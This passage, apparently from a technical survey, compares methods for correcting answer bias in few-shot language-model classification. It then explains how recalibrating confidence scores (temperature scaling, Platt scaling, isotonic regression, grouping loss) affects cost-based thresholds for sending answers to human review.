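In other cases, calibration slightly lowered accuracy. With eight examples, the large model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3% on SST-2 and from 66.2% to 65.5% on RTE. Accuracy on SST-2 was already close to its ceiling. RTE had more room for improvement, so either its remaining errors must have had a cause other than bias, or the dummy inputs must have given a poor estimate of the bias.

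Averaging Zhao and colleagues' figures over the six classification tasks gives these gains in percentage points:

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 16.6 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

The large model gains most from calibration when it has no examples. A few examples already remove much of its answer bias, whereas the small model seems to pick up new biases from them.

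The correction also made accuracy depend less on which examples were in the prompt. For the large model on AG News with four examples, the standard deviation across the five sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3, while mean accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. For someone who has only one set of examples and no test data, the smaller spread may matter more than the average gain, because it makes a very bad result less likely. This reduction was common, but for the small model on TREC with eight examples, the standard deviation rose from 8.0 points to 11.4.

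Zhao and colleagues chose their combination of three dummy inputs because it worked best on AG News, then used it in all their experiments. This slightly favours the correction on AG News. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy there was 66.5% with the combination, 64.5% with "N/A" alone, and 48.5% without the correction.

On tasks where the model writes its answer rather than choosing a label, the gains from calibration mostly disappeared once the prompt had several examples. With no examples, calibration raised the large model's accuracy on LAMA from 23.5% to 30.1%, but with eight, accuracy slipped from 63.8% to 63.6%. On the four copying tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model gained between 0 and 1.1 points with eight examples. These answers are all short, and the method corrects only their first token, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it would help with a summary or a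 letter.

### Harder tasks on PaLM 2

Zhou and colleagues argued in 2023 that earlier tests had relied on fairly simple, single-sentence tasks. They chose 13 tasks, most of which involve comparing two texts, and ran them on two sizes of PaLM 2, then Google's leading model. Each prompt had one example per class, and they repeated each test with five different sets of examples. Batch calibration raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% on the smaller model and from 75.2% to 81.1% on the larger.

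Contextual calibration did much worse here. It lowered the smaller model's average to 62.4%, largely because of tasks with two texts, which a dummy input represents poorly. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.9%. Contextual calibration raised the average of the larger model in the same family to 77.8%.

The QNLI results also show that answer bias can distort comparisons between models. Without correction, the smaller PaLM 2 scored 81.2% and the larger 64.7%, so the larger model appeared worse at the task. With batch calibration, the smaller scored 82.5% and the larger 87.9%. The larger model could evidently tell matching sentences from others, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

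Batch calibration lowered the larger model's accuracy on three tasks, by between 1.6 and 3.0 points. In two of these, MRPC and QQP, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues' adjustable version, which uses labelled data to set the strength of the correction, gives an idea of how much a poor estimate of the bias can lower accuracy. On the smaller model with one fixed set of examples, it raised accuracy on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3% and on CB from 75.0% to 83.9%, but five other tasks lost up to 1.8 points and the average rose by only 1.0. This version needs many more labelled examples than a few-shot prompt contains (128 per class, if "shot" means the same as elsewhere in the paper).

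On RTE, Zhou and colleagues also varied the choice of examples, their order, the prompt's wording and the label words. Corrected accuracy changed little with the order, and correction largely restored accuracy even when they used pairs of emoji as label words. This supports the GPT-3 finding that correction makes results less sensitive to the prompt, though for only one task.

### Instruction-tuned models

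Most people now use models trained further to follow instructions. Gundem and colleagues tested three open ones with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They compared supervised calibration with the uncorrected models and with contextual, domain-context and batch calibration. They used nine datasets, with 256 test items and five random sets of examples for each.

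The main measure is macro-F1. A class's F1 score combines the share of answers with that label that are right and the share of the class's inputs that get the label. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Supervised calibration had the highest average macro-F1 for every model and number of examples, with an average gain of 11.1 points over the uncorrected models. Its average gains in accuracy were smaller, at 5.0 to 12.0 points with eight examples. With four examples, it lowered Mistral's average accuracy from 77.0% to 75.6% and was less accurate than batch calibration on the other two models.

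An organisation may choose a different method depending on whether it compares accuracy or macro-F1. With eight examples, uncorrected Qwen2 gave every tweet in a hate-speech set the same label, which was right for 157 of the 256 tweets, or 61.3%. Supervised calibration lowered accuracy to 59.4% but raised macro-F1 from 38.0 to 53.6, because the model used both labels. This is an improvement if the aim is to find hateful tweets, despite the lower accuracy.

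Contextual calibration failed worse on the same tweets. With eight examples, its accuracy was 38.67% for all three models and all five sets of examples. A model would get exactly this score by giving all 256 tweets the label that is correct for 99 of them. The macro-F1 confirms this. That label's F1 would be 2 × 99 / (256 + 99) = 0.558 and the other label's would be zero, which average to 0.279. Gundem and colleagues report 27.89 on a scale of 100.

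Correction only switched Qwen2 from one constant answer to the other, but Mistral had been a working classifier before the correction, with 60.9% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 59.6. A correction can make every answer the same when a dummy input gives one label a higher probability than any real tweet does. This fault is easy to detect without labeled data by counting how often each corrected answer appears.

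On SST-5 with eight examples, supervised calibration raised Qwen2's accuracy to 44%, while the three simpler methods left it at about 24%. A version of supervised calibration that fitted only an intercept scored 22%, so the gain came from also fitting the slope. On the other two models, though, contextual calibration was more accurate than supervised calibration, raising Mistral from 23.1% to 54.2% and Llama 2 from 23.1% to 50.1%. But its macro-F1 was much lower than supervised calibration's, at 28 compared with 45 on Mistral, which suggests that it got many answers right while doing poorly on some of the five grades.

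Some of supervised calibration's gain may come from averaging over many shorter prompts, which can reduce the effect of an unlucky order of examples, rather than from correcting bias. The simpler methods used a single prompt. A comparison with an uncorrected model averaged over the same shorter prompts would separate the two effects. The restraints on the fit also matter. In one of Gundem and colleagues' tests, the uncorrected model had an accuracy of 75.9%. Fitting slopes and intercepts without restraints lowered this to 72.9%, and adding both restraints raised it to 78.8%.

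### Examples chosen for each input

Tan and colleagues tested their method on prompts that changed with each input. A search program picked the three labelled examples that shared the most words with the input. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on eight datasets.

Surprise calibration, which predicts the prior from how improbable the example labels were, raised average accuracy from 74.1% to 78.7% on the smaller model and from 77.4% to 81.0% on the larger. About half of the larger model's average gain came from one dataset, MNLI, where the task is to determine whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy there rose from 67.0% to 81.2%. On three of the eight datasets, the larger model gained less than half a percentage point.

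Repeating contextual calibration for every new prompt worked less well than batch calibration with one fixed estimate for all prompts. Contextual calibration measures the bias of the actual prompt, but it uses dummy inputs, while the fixed estimate came from real ones. Repeated contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's average to 72.8% and raised the larger's only to 78.2%, compared with 76.5% and 78.8% for batch calibration.

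The gain shrank with more examples but did not disappear. For the 7-billion-parameter model, surprise calibration added 5.4 points with one example per prompt and 2.9 with five. On the four datasets that Tan and colleagues considered most difficult, it still added 2.4 points with both 10 and 15 examples. In a few cases it lowered accuracy, for example by about 2 points on SST-2 when the smaller model had one or two examples.

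Surprise calibration needs labelled data to train its small network, and the datasets in these tests had between 1,564 and 15,000 training items. Anyone with that many labelled items could instead train a classifier or adjust the language model. Tan and colleagues compare their method only with other corrections, so it isn't clear that correcting answer bias is the best use of the labels.

### Labels of several words

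The GPT-3 experiments mostly used short label words, but real categories often have longer names, such as "card delivery estimate". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested eight datasets with such labels, using five examples per prompt. On questions from Yahoo, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters strongly favoured short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" when its outputs were not corrected. Adjusting only for length created a new bias towards labels with predictable endings. Once the model has produced "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain, which raises the label's average token probability whatever the question is about.

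Their method, which adjusts for length and then divides by dummy-input probabilities, raised Llama's average macro-F1 from 54.2 to 63.5. On Mistral 7B, it raised the average from 49.7 to 60.3. The effect depends heavily on the number of classes:

| Dataset | Classes | Llama 3.1 8B, uncorrected macro-F1 | Corrected macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 42.3 | 38.2 |
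| DBPedia | 14 | 83.4 | 92.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 37.8 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 55.9 | 73.1 |

At least 72 of the labels in Banking77 (a set of questions from bank customers) never appear in the prompt, whereas the classes in AG News and SST-5 all fit. The model then has little basis for choosing a label except how natural each one sounds, so the bias is large and there is more of it to correct.

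Some of that bias arises because the researchers left instructions and lists of labels out of the prompt, so that the results would depend less on prompt design. Someone sorting bank questions would normally give the model the 77 categories. That might remove part of the bias before any correction, so these gains likely overstate what such a user would see. Gundem and colleagues' prompts were similarly bare. For film reviews, they consisted of the word "sentence" with the text and the word "sentiment" with the label. Their models were trained to follow instructions, but the prompt templates contained none.

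### Tests run by a method's own inventors

In all five papers, the researchers who proposed a method also ran the comparison that favours it. This is normal in the field, and it doesn't mean that the figures are wrong. But inventors choose the tasks, number of examples and prompt wording, and they know how to get the best from their own method. One check is to see how a method does in tests by other teams. Three of the papers report average accuracy for both contextual and batch calibration. This table gives the change from the uncorrected model in percentage points:

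| Test | Model | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | Method proposed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, one example per class | PaLM 2-S | −3.8 | +8.2 | Batch calibration |
| | PaLM 2-L | +2.7 | +5.9 | Batch calibration |
| Gundem and colleagues, eight examples | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | −1.7 | +8.3 | +12.0 |
| | Llama-2-7B-chat | −3.0 | −0.1 | +5.0 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | −3.9 | −1.9 | +7.3 |
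| Tan and colleagues, three examples | Qwen2.5-3B | −1.3 | +2.4 | +4.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.8 | +1.4 | +3.5 |

Contextual calibration lowered average accuracy in five of the seven rows. Batch calibration raised it by 6 to 8 points in its inventors' test, but in other teams' tests the change ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 8.3. Batch calibration still does fairly well overall, since it adds almost no computation and rarely lowered average accuracy by much. Supervised and surprise calibration have the best figures in their own rows, but all of those tests were run by teams with a stake in the methods. Given what happened to the older methods, it seems reasonable to expect the newer ones' gains to shrink when other teams test them.

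The tasks, models and prompts differ between rows, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change in a method's results comes from who ran the test. For example, Zhou and colleagues mostly used tasks with pairs of texts, which are difficult for methods that calibrate with dummy inputs. A fair ranking would need one team to run all the methods on the same recent models, with tasks and prompts fixed in advance.

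### Known answers and known class shares

These benchmarks are good for testing whether a correction raises accuracy for a given model, prompt and mix of classes. Each test uses five sets of examples, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on the choice of examples. The benchmarks are much less informative about tasks with many acceptable answers, such as chatbot replies or summaries, because these tasks have no fixed list of labels whose probabilities a program could compare.

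The mix of classes is a more immediate concern for classification. SST-2 and DBPedia have equal numbers of items in each class, as most corrections assume. An organisation sorting its own messages may not know the mix, which may change from week to week. A test on balanced data can't show the accuracy that batch calibration loses when one class dominates.

The comparisons also give some methods easier access to data than they would have in use. Tan and colleagues estimated batch calibration's bias from the entire test set, and Gundem and colleagues used 128 of their test items. Neither used the labels, but a working system would have to classify its first inputs before it had seen the rest. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten inputs are enough, which suggests that this is a small problem when the inputs arrive in random order. It would be a bigger problem if they arrived in runs of the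 same class.

### Whether stronger models still benefit

Contextual calibration is the only method tested on both GPT-3 and the later instruction-tuned models. These are the accuracies with eight examples, before and after correction:

| Model | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 54.0% → 82.0% | 50.8% → 72.7% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 95.6% → 95.3% | 79.1% → 84.3% |
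| Llama-2-7B-chat | 94.3% → 94.8% | 80.1% → 76.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.5% → 94.4% | 76.9% → 74.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 76.1% → 89.5% | 73.2% → 84.0% |

On SST-2, the gain depends on the model's starting accuracy. Models already at about 95% hardly change, whatever their age, while Qwen2 gains 13 points even though it is several years newer than GPT-3. On AG News, Llama 2 and Mistral have plenty of room to improve but lose accuracy, so a low starting score doesn't guarantee that correction will help. Newer models evidently can have strong answer bias, but dummy inputs don't always measure it correctly.

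Comparing sizes within a family gives a cleaner test of the effect of size, because the models have similar training and face the same tasks. Larger models usually gain fewer points from calibration, but they also make fewer errors without it, and the share of those errors that calibration removes barely declines with size. Batch calibration added 8.2 points to the smaller PaLM 2 and 5.9 to the larger, removing about 24% of the uncorrected model's errors in both cases. Surprise calibration added 4.6 points to the smaller Qwen2.5 and 3.5 to the larger, removing 18% and 16% of their errors.

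Supervised calibration adds little to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. It raises accuracy on AG News from 87.2% to 88.1%, which is within the margin of error, and adds about half a point on the other two datasets tried at this size, both film reviews. Gundem and colleagues argue that the gains persist or even grow with model size, citing a rise in calibrated accuracy on AG News from 78.1% with the 7-billion model to 88.1% with the larger one. But that rise includes the benefit of using a larger model. There is more to gain on tasks with many labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that their correction also helps Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and narrows the gap between large and small models.

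The newest models in these five papers, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024, and none of the tests involves a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Such a model may be harder to correct with these methods, which compare the probabilities of the label words directly after the input. A reasoning model's label comes after a long passage of its own text, which may already contain the answer, so the label's probability could be close to 0 or 1 by then. Any bias would have entered earlier, while the model was writing its reasoning. A dummy input such as "N/A" would also lead to different reasoning than a real input, so its label probabilities might reveal little about the bias in real answers.

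For a current model, a sensible first step is to count how often it gives each answer under the chosen prompt and compare the counts with those in a small labelled sample. If the model overuses one label, batch calibration is a reasonable correction to try because it takes little computation, and the same sample can be used to check whether it helps. If the model is already accurate and its answers match the real mix of classes, these experiments give little reason to expect a gain.

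## What recalibration can and cannot do for a review threshold

The costs of errors and reviews determine where to put a review threshold if the confidence scores match accuracy. Recalibration can make the scores match, but if it only rescales a single score, it can't make right answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

### A threshold from the costs of errors and reviews

Suppose that an accepted error costs 40, a review costs 2, and the reviewer always fixes the error. If an answer has a chance p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p) × 40 on average, and reviewing it costs 2. Accepting is cheaper when

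(1 − p) × 40 < 2, or p > 1 − 2/40 = 0.95

At exactly 0.95 the two options cost the same. The examples below accept such answers.

This applies a rule that Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that can decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the system rejects when its highest class probability is at most 1 − c. Here c is 2/40, or 0.05. The rejection cost can vary from input to input. For example, if a long contract costs 8 to review instead of 2, its threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.80.

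Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share r of them, a review costs 2 plus the expected cost of the errors that get through, (1 − p) × (1 − r) × 40. Accepting is then cheaper when

p > 1 − 2 / (40r)

With r = 0.5 the threshold falls to 0.90, because each review now prevents half as much damage at the same cost. If reviewers caught only 5% of errors, the threshold would be zero and no review would be worth its cost. Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. If they do this to 2% of right answers and catch half the errors, the threshold falls further, to 0.87. A later section covers studies that measure these rates.

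A single threshold also assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of item. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule for a fallible expert, which is to hand over the decision when the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Under this rule, a more certain answer is sometimes more worth reviewing than a less certain one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the reviewer catches 10% of errors on that subject, review saves 0.4 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.6 on average, which is less than it costs. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right and the reviewer catches 90% of errors on that subject, review saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 = 3.6 on average, so the answer is worth sending.

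### What a wrong score costs

Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but a system has only an estimate, its confidence score. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

Suppose that answers with a score of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. The system accepts them, at an average cost of 0.20 × 40 = 8 each, when a review would have cost 2. The loss is 6 per answer, or 6,000 for every thousand. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive a general formula for this loss. With perfect reviewers and these costs, it is

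loss per answer = 40 × |real accuracy − 0.95|

if the score and the real accuracy lie on different sides of the threshold, and zero otherwise. Four cases show how it works:

| Score | Real accuracy | Decision based on the score | Cheaper decision | Loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Accept | Review | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | Review | Accept | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | Accept | Accept | 0 |
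| 0.80 | 0.50 | Review | Review | 0 |

The answers at 0.80 are badly overconfident and would add a lot to the ECE, but they do no harm because they go to a reviewer anyway. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule, which requires only knowing which side of the threshold the true probability is on. Overconfidence can waste much more than underconfidence here. An unnecessary review wastes at most 2, whereas accepting an answer that is certain to be wrong wastes 38.

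One way to repair the decision is to recalibrate the scores and keep the threshold at 0.95. Another is to leave the scores alone and move the threshold to the raw score at which real accuracy reaches 0.95. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that both remove all the loss from miscalibration if accuracy never falls as the score rises. Both need the same marked examples to measure how accurate the answers are at each score. Unlike moving the threshold, recalibration still works if accuracy falls somewhere along the scale, provided the recalibration map can reverse the order of scores there. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that no other rule based on the score alone does better than comparing the perfectly recalibrated score with the cost-based threshold.

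### Three recalibration maps

All three of the usual methods start with a sample of outputs that people have marked right or wrong. A program fits a function, the recalibration map, that turns raw scores into corrected ones, and the language model itself doesn't change. Take an invented sample of 400 marked answers, 100 at each of four scores. The table shows how many were right and what each method makes of the scores:

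| Raw score | Right answers out of 100 | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 41 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 97 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

**Temperature scaling** raises every answer's probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one:

new p_k = p_k^β / (p_1^β + … + p_K^β)

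Here K is the number of possible answers and β is 1/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. Users set this same temperature to control how varied generated text is, but here a program fits it to data. It picks the β that gives the marked outcomes the highest total log-probability. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this fit has a single best value as long as the sample contains at least one error. It also shows that the formula gives the same result from probabilities as from the model's raw outputs, which is useful when a provider releases only probabilities.

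For a single confidence score, the two "answers" are right and wrong, and the formula multiplies the score's log-odds by β. The best β for the 400 answers is about 0.45, which is a temperature of 2.2. It changes a score of 0.95 to 0.79, close to the actual accuracy of 0.80. But temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so it still gives a score of 0.55 to answers that are right 41% of the time.

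If the sample contains no errors, the best temperature is zero, which pushes every score above 0.5 to 1. This could easily happen with a small sample, since a model that is right 95% of the time would produce 50 right answers in a row about 8% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping β at or below 1 so the map can never make the model more confident.

**Platt scaling** adds a shift to the multiplication:

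new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × z + b))

Here z is the log-odds of the confidence score. The program fits a and b the same way it fits β. For the 400 answers, a is 0.85 and b is −1.12. With the shift, the map can give the lowest group a score of 0.32. If a model states its confidence as "100%", the log-odds are infinite, so the program has to cap the scores first, for example at 0.99.

**Isotonic regression** has no formula for the curve. It looks for the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error:

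minimise Σ (f(s_i) − y_i)², with f(s) ≤ f(t) whenever s < t

where s_i is the raw score of answer i and y_i is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One way to compute it is to go through the answers from the lowest score to the highest and merge neighbouring groups whenever accuracy falls. In the sample, accuracy drops from 41% at 0.60 to 39% at 0.80, so the program merges the two groups and gives both 0.40. The other groups keep their own accuracy.

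A flexible map can fit the data more closely, but it also fits chance variation. Of the 100 answers scored 0.99, 97 were right. Isotonic regression assigns these answers 0.97, which puts them above the threshold, while Platt scaling assigns them 0.94, which sends them to review. If their real accuracy were 94%, a sample of 100 would contain 97 or more right answers about one time in seven, so 100 marked answers are too few to show which decision costs less. The next section covers methods that use held-out data to guarantee a limit on the error rate.

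Temperature scaling, the simplest map, often did best in the tests that made it popular. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of their 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling and to 5.0% with isotonic regression. Fitting a full matrix of weights for the 100 classes raised it to 25.5%, because the matrix had far too many parameters for the data. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, isotonic regression did better than temperature scaling (1.7% compared with 2.6%). The ranking of methods may not carry over to current language models, because these tests used older image and document classifiers.

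### Why the order of the answers stays the same

A map is strictly increasing if a higher raw score always gets a higher corrected score. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing when applied to a single score, and Platt scaling is when *a* is positive. Such a map changes the scores but keeps the answers in the same order.

AUROC therefore stays the same, and so does the risk–coverage curve. At 80% coverage, for example, the system accepts the 80% of answers with the highest scores, and these are the same answers before and after the correction. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, state this as a general limit on order-preserving repair. The invented sample of 400 answers shows what changes and what doesn't:

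| Score | Brier score | AUROC | Total cost with a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.224 | 0.784 | 1,320 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.191 | 0.784 | 800 |
| Platt scaling | 0.174 | 0.784 | 800 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.167 | 0.787 | 720 |

With the raw scores, the system accepts the groups at 0.95 and 0.99. The 23 errors in those groups cost 920, and reviewing the other 200 answers costs 400. All three maps send the 0.95 group to review, which saves 600. Temperature and Platt scaling also send the 0.99 group to review, which adds 80 to the cost in this sample. Recalibration is clearly worthwhile for this fixed cut-off, even though it hardly changes how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

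Now suppose the team can check only 20% of the 400 answers, so it takes the 80 with the lowest scores. With the raw scores, all 80 come from the 100 answers scored 0.60, and about 47 of them are wrong. After temperature or Platt scaling, the 80 still come from those 100 answers, and the team finds the same number of errors. A strictly increasing map keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve this queue, however accurate the corrected scores are.

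Isotonic regression is a slight exception because it creates ties, giving the 200 lowest-scoring answers the same score. If the queue picks 80 of them at random, about 48 are wrong. The small gains in errors found and in AUROC come from the dip between 0.60 and 0.80, which could well be chance. If the real accuracies were 30% and 50%, 80 reviews in raw-score order would find 56 errors, compared with 48 using the tied scores. Using the raw score to break ties avoids this loss.

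Recalibration can still help a team with such a queue judge whether it reviews enough answers. After the 80 reviews, the lowest-scoring answers left have a corrected score of about 0.40. Checking one of them costs 2 and prevents an average loss of 0.60 × 40 = 24, so the team has good reason to add reviewers.

### When recalibration does reorder answers

Temperature scaling can change the order of a queue when there are more than two possible answers. It keeps the ranking of the answers to each question, so the model's choice never changes. But the new top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Here are two questions with three possible answers each, at a temperature of 2:

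| Question | Original probabilities | Top probability after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 | 0.49 |

A queue that sends the item with the lower top probability to a reviewer would pick B before the scaling and A afterwards. Whether that finds more errors depends on the model and the task. It would help if the model is wrong more often when it spreads its probability over several alternatives than when it splits it between two. Applying an increasing function to the top probability alone keeps the original order.

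Answer-bias correction can reorder a queue even with two classes. The "N/A" correction from earlier divides the odds of "Positive" by 1.618. Suppose one review has a "Positive" probability of 0.80 and another has 0.25, which makes the second answer "Negative" with a confidence of 0.75. The correction lowers the first confidence to 0.71 and raises the second to 0.83. Both answers stay the same, but the first review now has the lower confidence, so it is the one to check first. This should improve the queue if the bias estimate is right, but could make it worse if the estimate is wrong.

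Both corrections are versions of the earlier formula with a matrix W and a vector b, applied to log-probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only version that never changes the chosen answer. It therefore can't correct wrong answers or raise few-shot accuracy.

### Noise, hidden information and mapping error

Dey and colleagues give a formula that separates the errors recalibration can fix from the ones it can't. It applies to the expected squared error of a confidence score, which is the Brier score when answers are simply right or wrong. Write s for the raw score and f for the recalibration map. Let Z stand for everything that a system could use to judge an answer, such as the question, the answer and the model's internal state. Then

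expected squared error = N + I + average of (f(s) − q(s))²

where q(s) is the real accuracy of answers with score s.

N is outcome noise, the uncertainty that would remain even with the best possible use of Z. I is the information in Z that is missing from the score. It is large when answers with the same score have different chances of being right. The last term is mapping error, the gap between the corrected score and real accuracy. The map f appears only in this term, so recalibration can't reduce the other two. In the sample of 400 answers, N and I add up to 0.167. Isotonic regression removed nearly all of the mapping error, so no other map of the same score could reduce the Brier score much further.

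In their main example, every answer gets a confidence of 0.8 and 80% of the answers are right. The wrong 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every error. If the model had originally stated 0.9, its expected squared error would have been

0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.17

Correcting 0.9 to 0.8 removes the mapping error of 0.01 and leaves 0.16. All of the remaining error comes from hidden information and none from outcome noise, because the type of question determines whether the answer is right.

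With the costs used above, correcting 0.9 to 0.8 changes nothing for reviewers. Both scores are below 0.95, so the system sends all 1,000 answers to a person, which costs 2,000. If the score separated the time conversions from the other answers, the system would send only those 200, which would cost 400. A team that can review only 200 answers has to choose them at random when the scores are identical, and would find about 40 of the 200 errors. With the better score, it would find them all.

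How much of the error counts as noise depends on what Z includes. If Z included only the length of the answer, and length were unrelated to time conversions, the whole 0.16 would be outcome noise. An "irreducible" error is therefore just one that nobody could predict from a particular set of inputs.

Requiring the map to preserve order can add another loss, which Dey and colleagues call the pooling gap. Suppose that scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally common, and that answers with those scores deserve grades of 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. Each score corresponds to a single grade, but the top two grades are in the wrong order. The best non-decreasing map gives 0, 0.75 and 0.75, with an average squared error of 1/24. A map that could swap the top two scores would have no error.

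### Grouping loss

The hidden-information term is also called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) explains it with a test that gives a group of patients a 0.6 probability of cancer. The test is calibrated if 60% of them have cancer, even if everyone in the first half of the group has it and only 20% of the second half do. The grouping loss is then 0.16, the variance of the true probabilities around 0.6. Another 0.08 is noise, because nobody can say which patients in the second half are ill.

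Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe the true probability for a single patient or answer. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux divide items with similar scores into regions with similar features, then compare accuracy across the regions. If answers at 0.7 are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another of equal size, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It could be larger, since accuracy may also vary within each region. Wide bins can make the estimate too high. If a bin runs from 0.5 to 1, differences in the scores themselves explain some of the variation in accuracy, and that part has to be subtracted. With this method, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, especially when the data differed from the training data.

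Grouping loss matters for a review threshold only when it hides answers that belong on the other side. If answers scored 0.8 are a mix of 70% and 90% groups, a threshold of 0.95 sends both groups to review, and telling them apart would save nothing. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* gives a lower bound for the cost of hidden information. For a calibrated score c below the threshold t, and an error cost of 40, the bound is

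40 × [grouping loss − c × (t − c)]

or zero if the bracket is negative. In the minutes-and-hours example this gives 40 × (0.16 − 0.8 × 0.15) = 1.6 per answer. This is exactly the saving from sending 200 answers instead of 1,000.

Hidden groups are more worrying above the threshold, because nobody checks those answers. Suppose that 1,000 answers have a calibrated score of 0.96, and all 40 errors are among 200 answers about little-known people. The system accepts all 1,000 answers, and the errors cost 1,600. Reviewing only those 200 answers would have cost 400.

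Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a pattern of this kind in the open model Mistral-7B. They asked it for the birth years of about 5,000 people and calculated its confidence from how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. Calibration was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people, and it was better for well-known people than for obscure ones.

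The estimated average grouping loss in this test was less than a sixth of the calibration loss. The estimate is only a lower bound, and an average over all answers gives little weight to small groups. The overall figure would badly mislead an organisation whose users mostly ask about one of those groups.

### What richer inputs can add

A system can recover hidden information only by using something besides the score. Chen and colleagues fit a separate map for each group of questions, which lowered both the Brier score and the grouping loss. The groups can come from known features such as nationality, or from a decision tree built on the model's internal state. Unlike a single map, separate maps can reorder the review queue. For example, an answer about an obscure person might drop from 0.90 to 0.60 while an answer about a famous person stays at 0.85.

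Dey and colleagues measured how much a richer predictor adds. They tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset and science questions from ARC. The richer predictor estimated the chance of a right answer from the chosen option, the model's internal state and the probabilities of all the options. They compared it with the increasing function of the original score that best fit its predictions.

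Using the richer predictor directly gave a better Brier score than the map, by 0.010 to 0.017, for all four models on BoolQ and one of the four on ARC. For the other three models on ARC, the difference was too uncertain to call. So the extra inputs contained useful information, but expressing it through the old score lost much of it. Compared with a predictor that already used the option probabilities, the internal state gave a clear improvement in only two of the eight cases.

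Some systems have to keep the single score, for example because the provider doesn't release the model's internal state or the richer predictor is too slow to run on every answer. A richer predictor can still help keep the map up to date. A map fitted to one kind of question may be wrong for another, and marking a new sample takes time. Dey and colleagues train the predictor on old marked answers, run it on new unmarked ones, and fit an isotonic map to its predictions instead of to human marks. In six tests where the difficulty, task or subject changed, this reduced the squared error by 5% to 16% compared with an isotonic map fitted to the old marks. Using the richer predictor directly did even better in all six tests.

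The method depends on the predictor being right on average at each score. If the predictor is too high by 0.08 at every score, the map will be too. More unmarked data won't reveal this error, so someone still has to mark some of the new answers to check for it.

Dividing the data into groups also leaves fewer marked examples in each. If 400 marked answers are split evenly between 20 groups, each group has only 20. A group with a true accuracy of 95% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so its measured accuracy could easily be 90% or 100%, on either side of the threshold. It is probably better to start with a few broad groups that people already suspect are different than with many narrow ones. Testing whether a lower Brier score from richer inputs leads to better review decisions requires simulated review queues, which a later section covers.

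## Setting a threshold with a bound on the error rate

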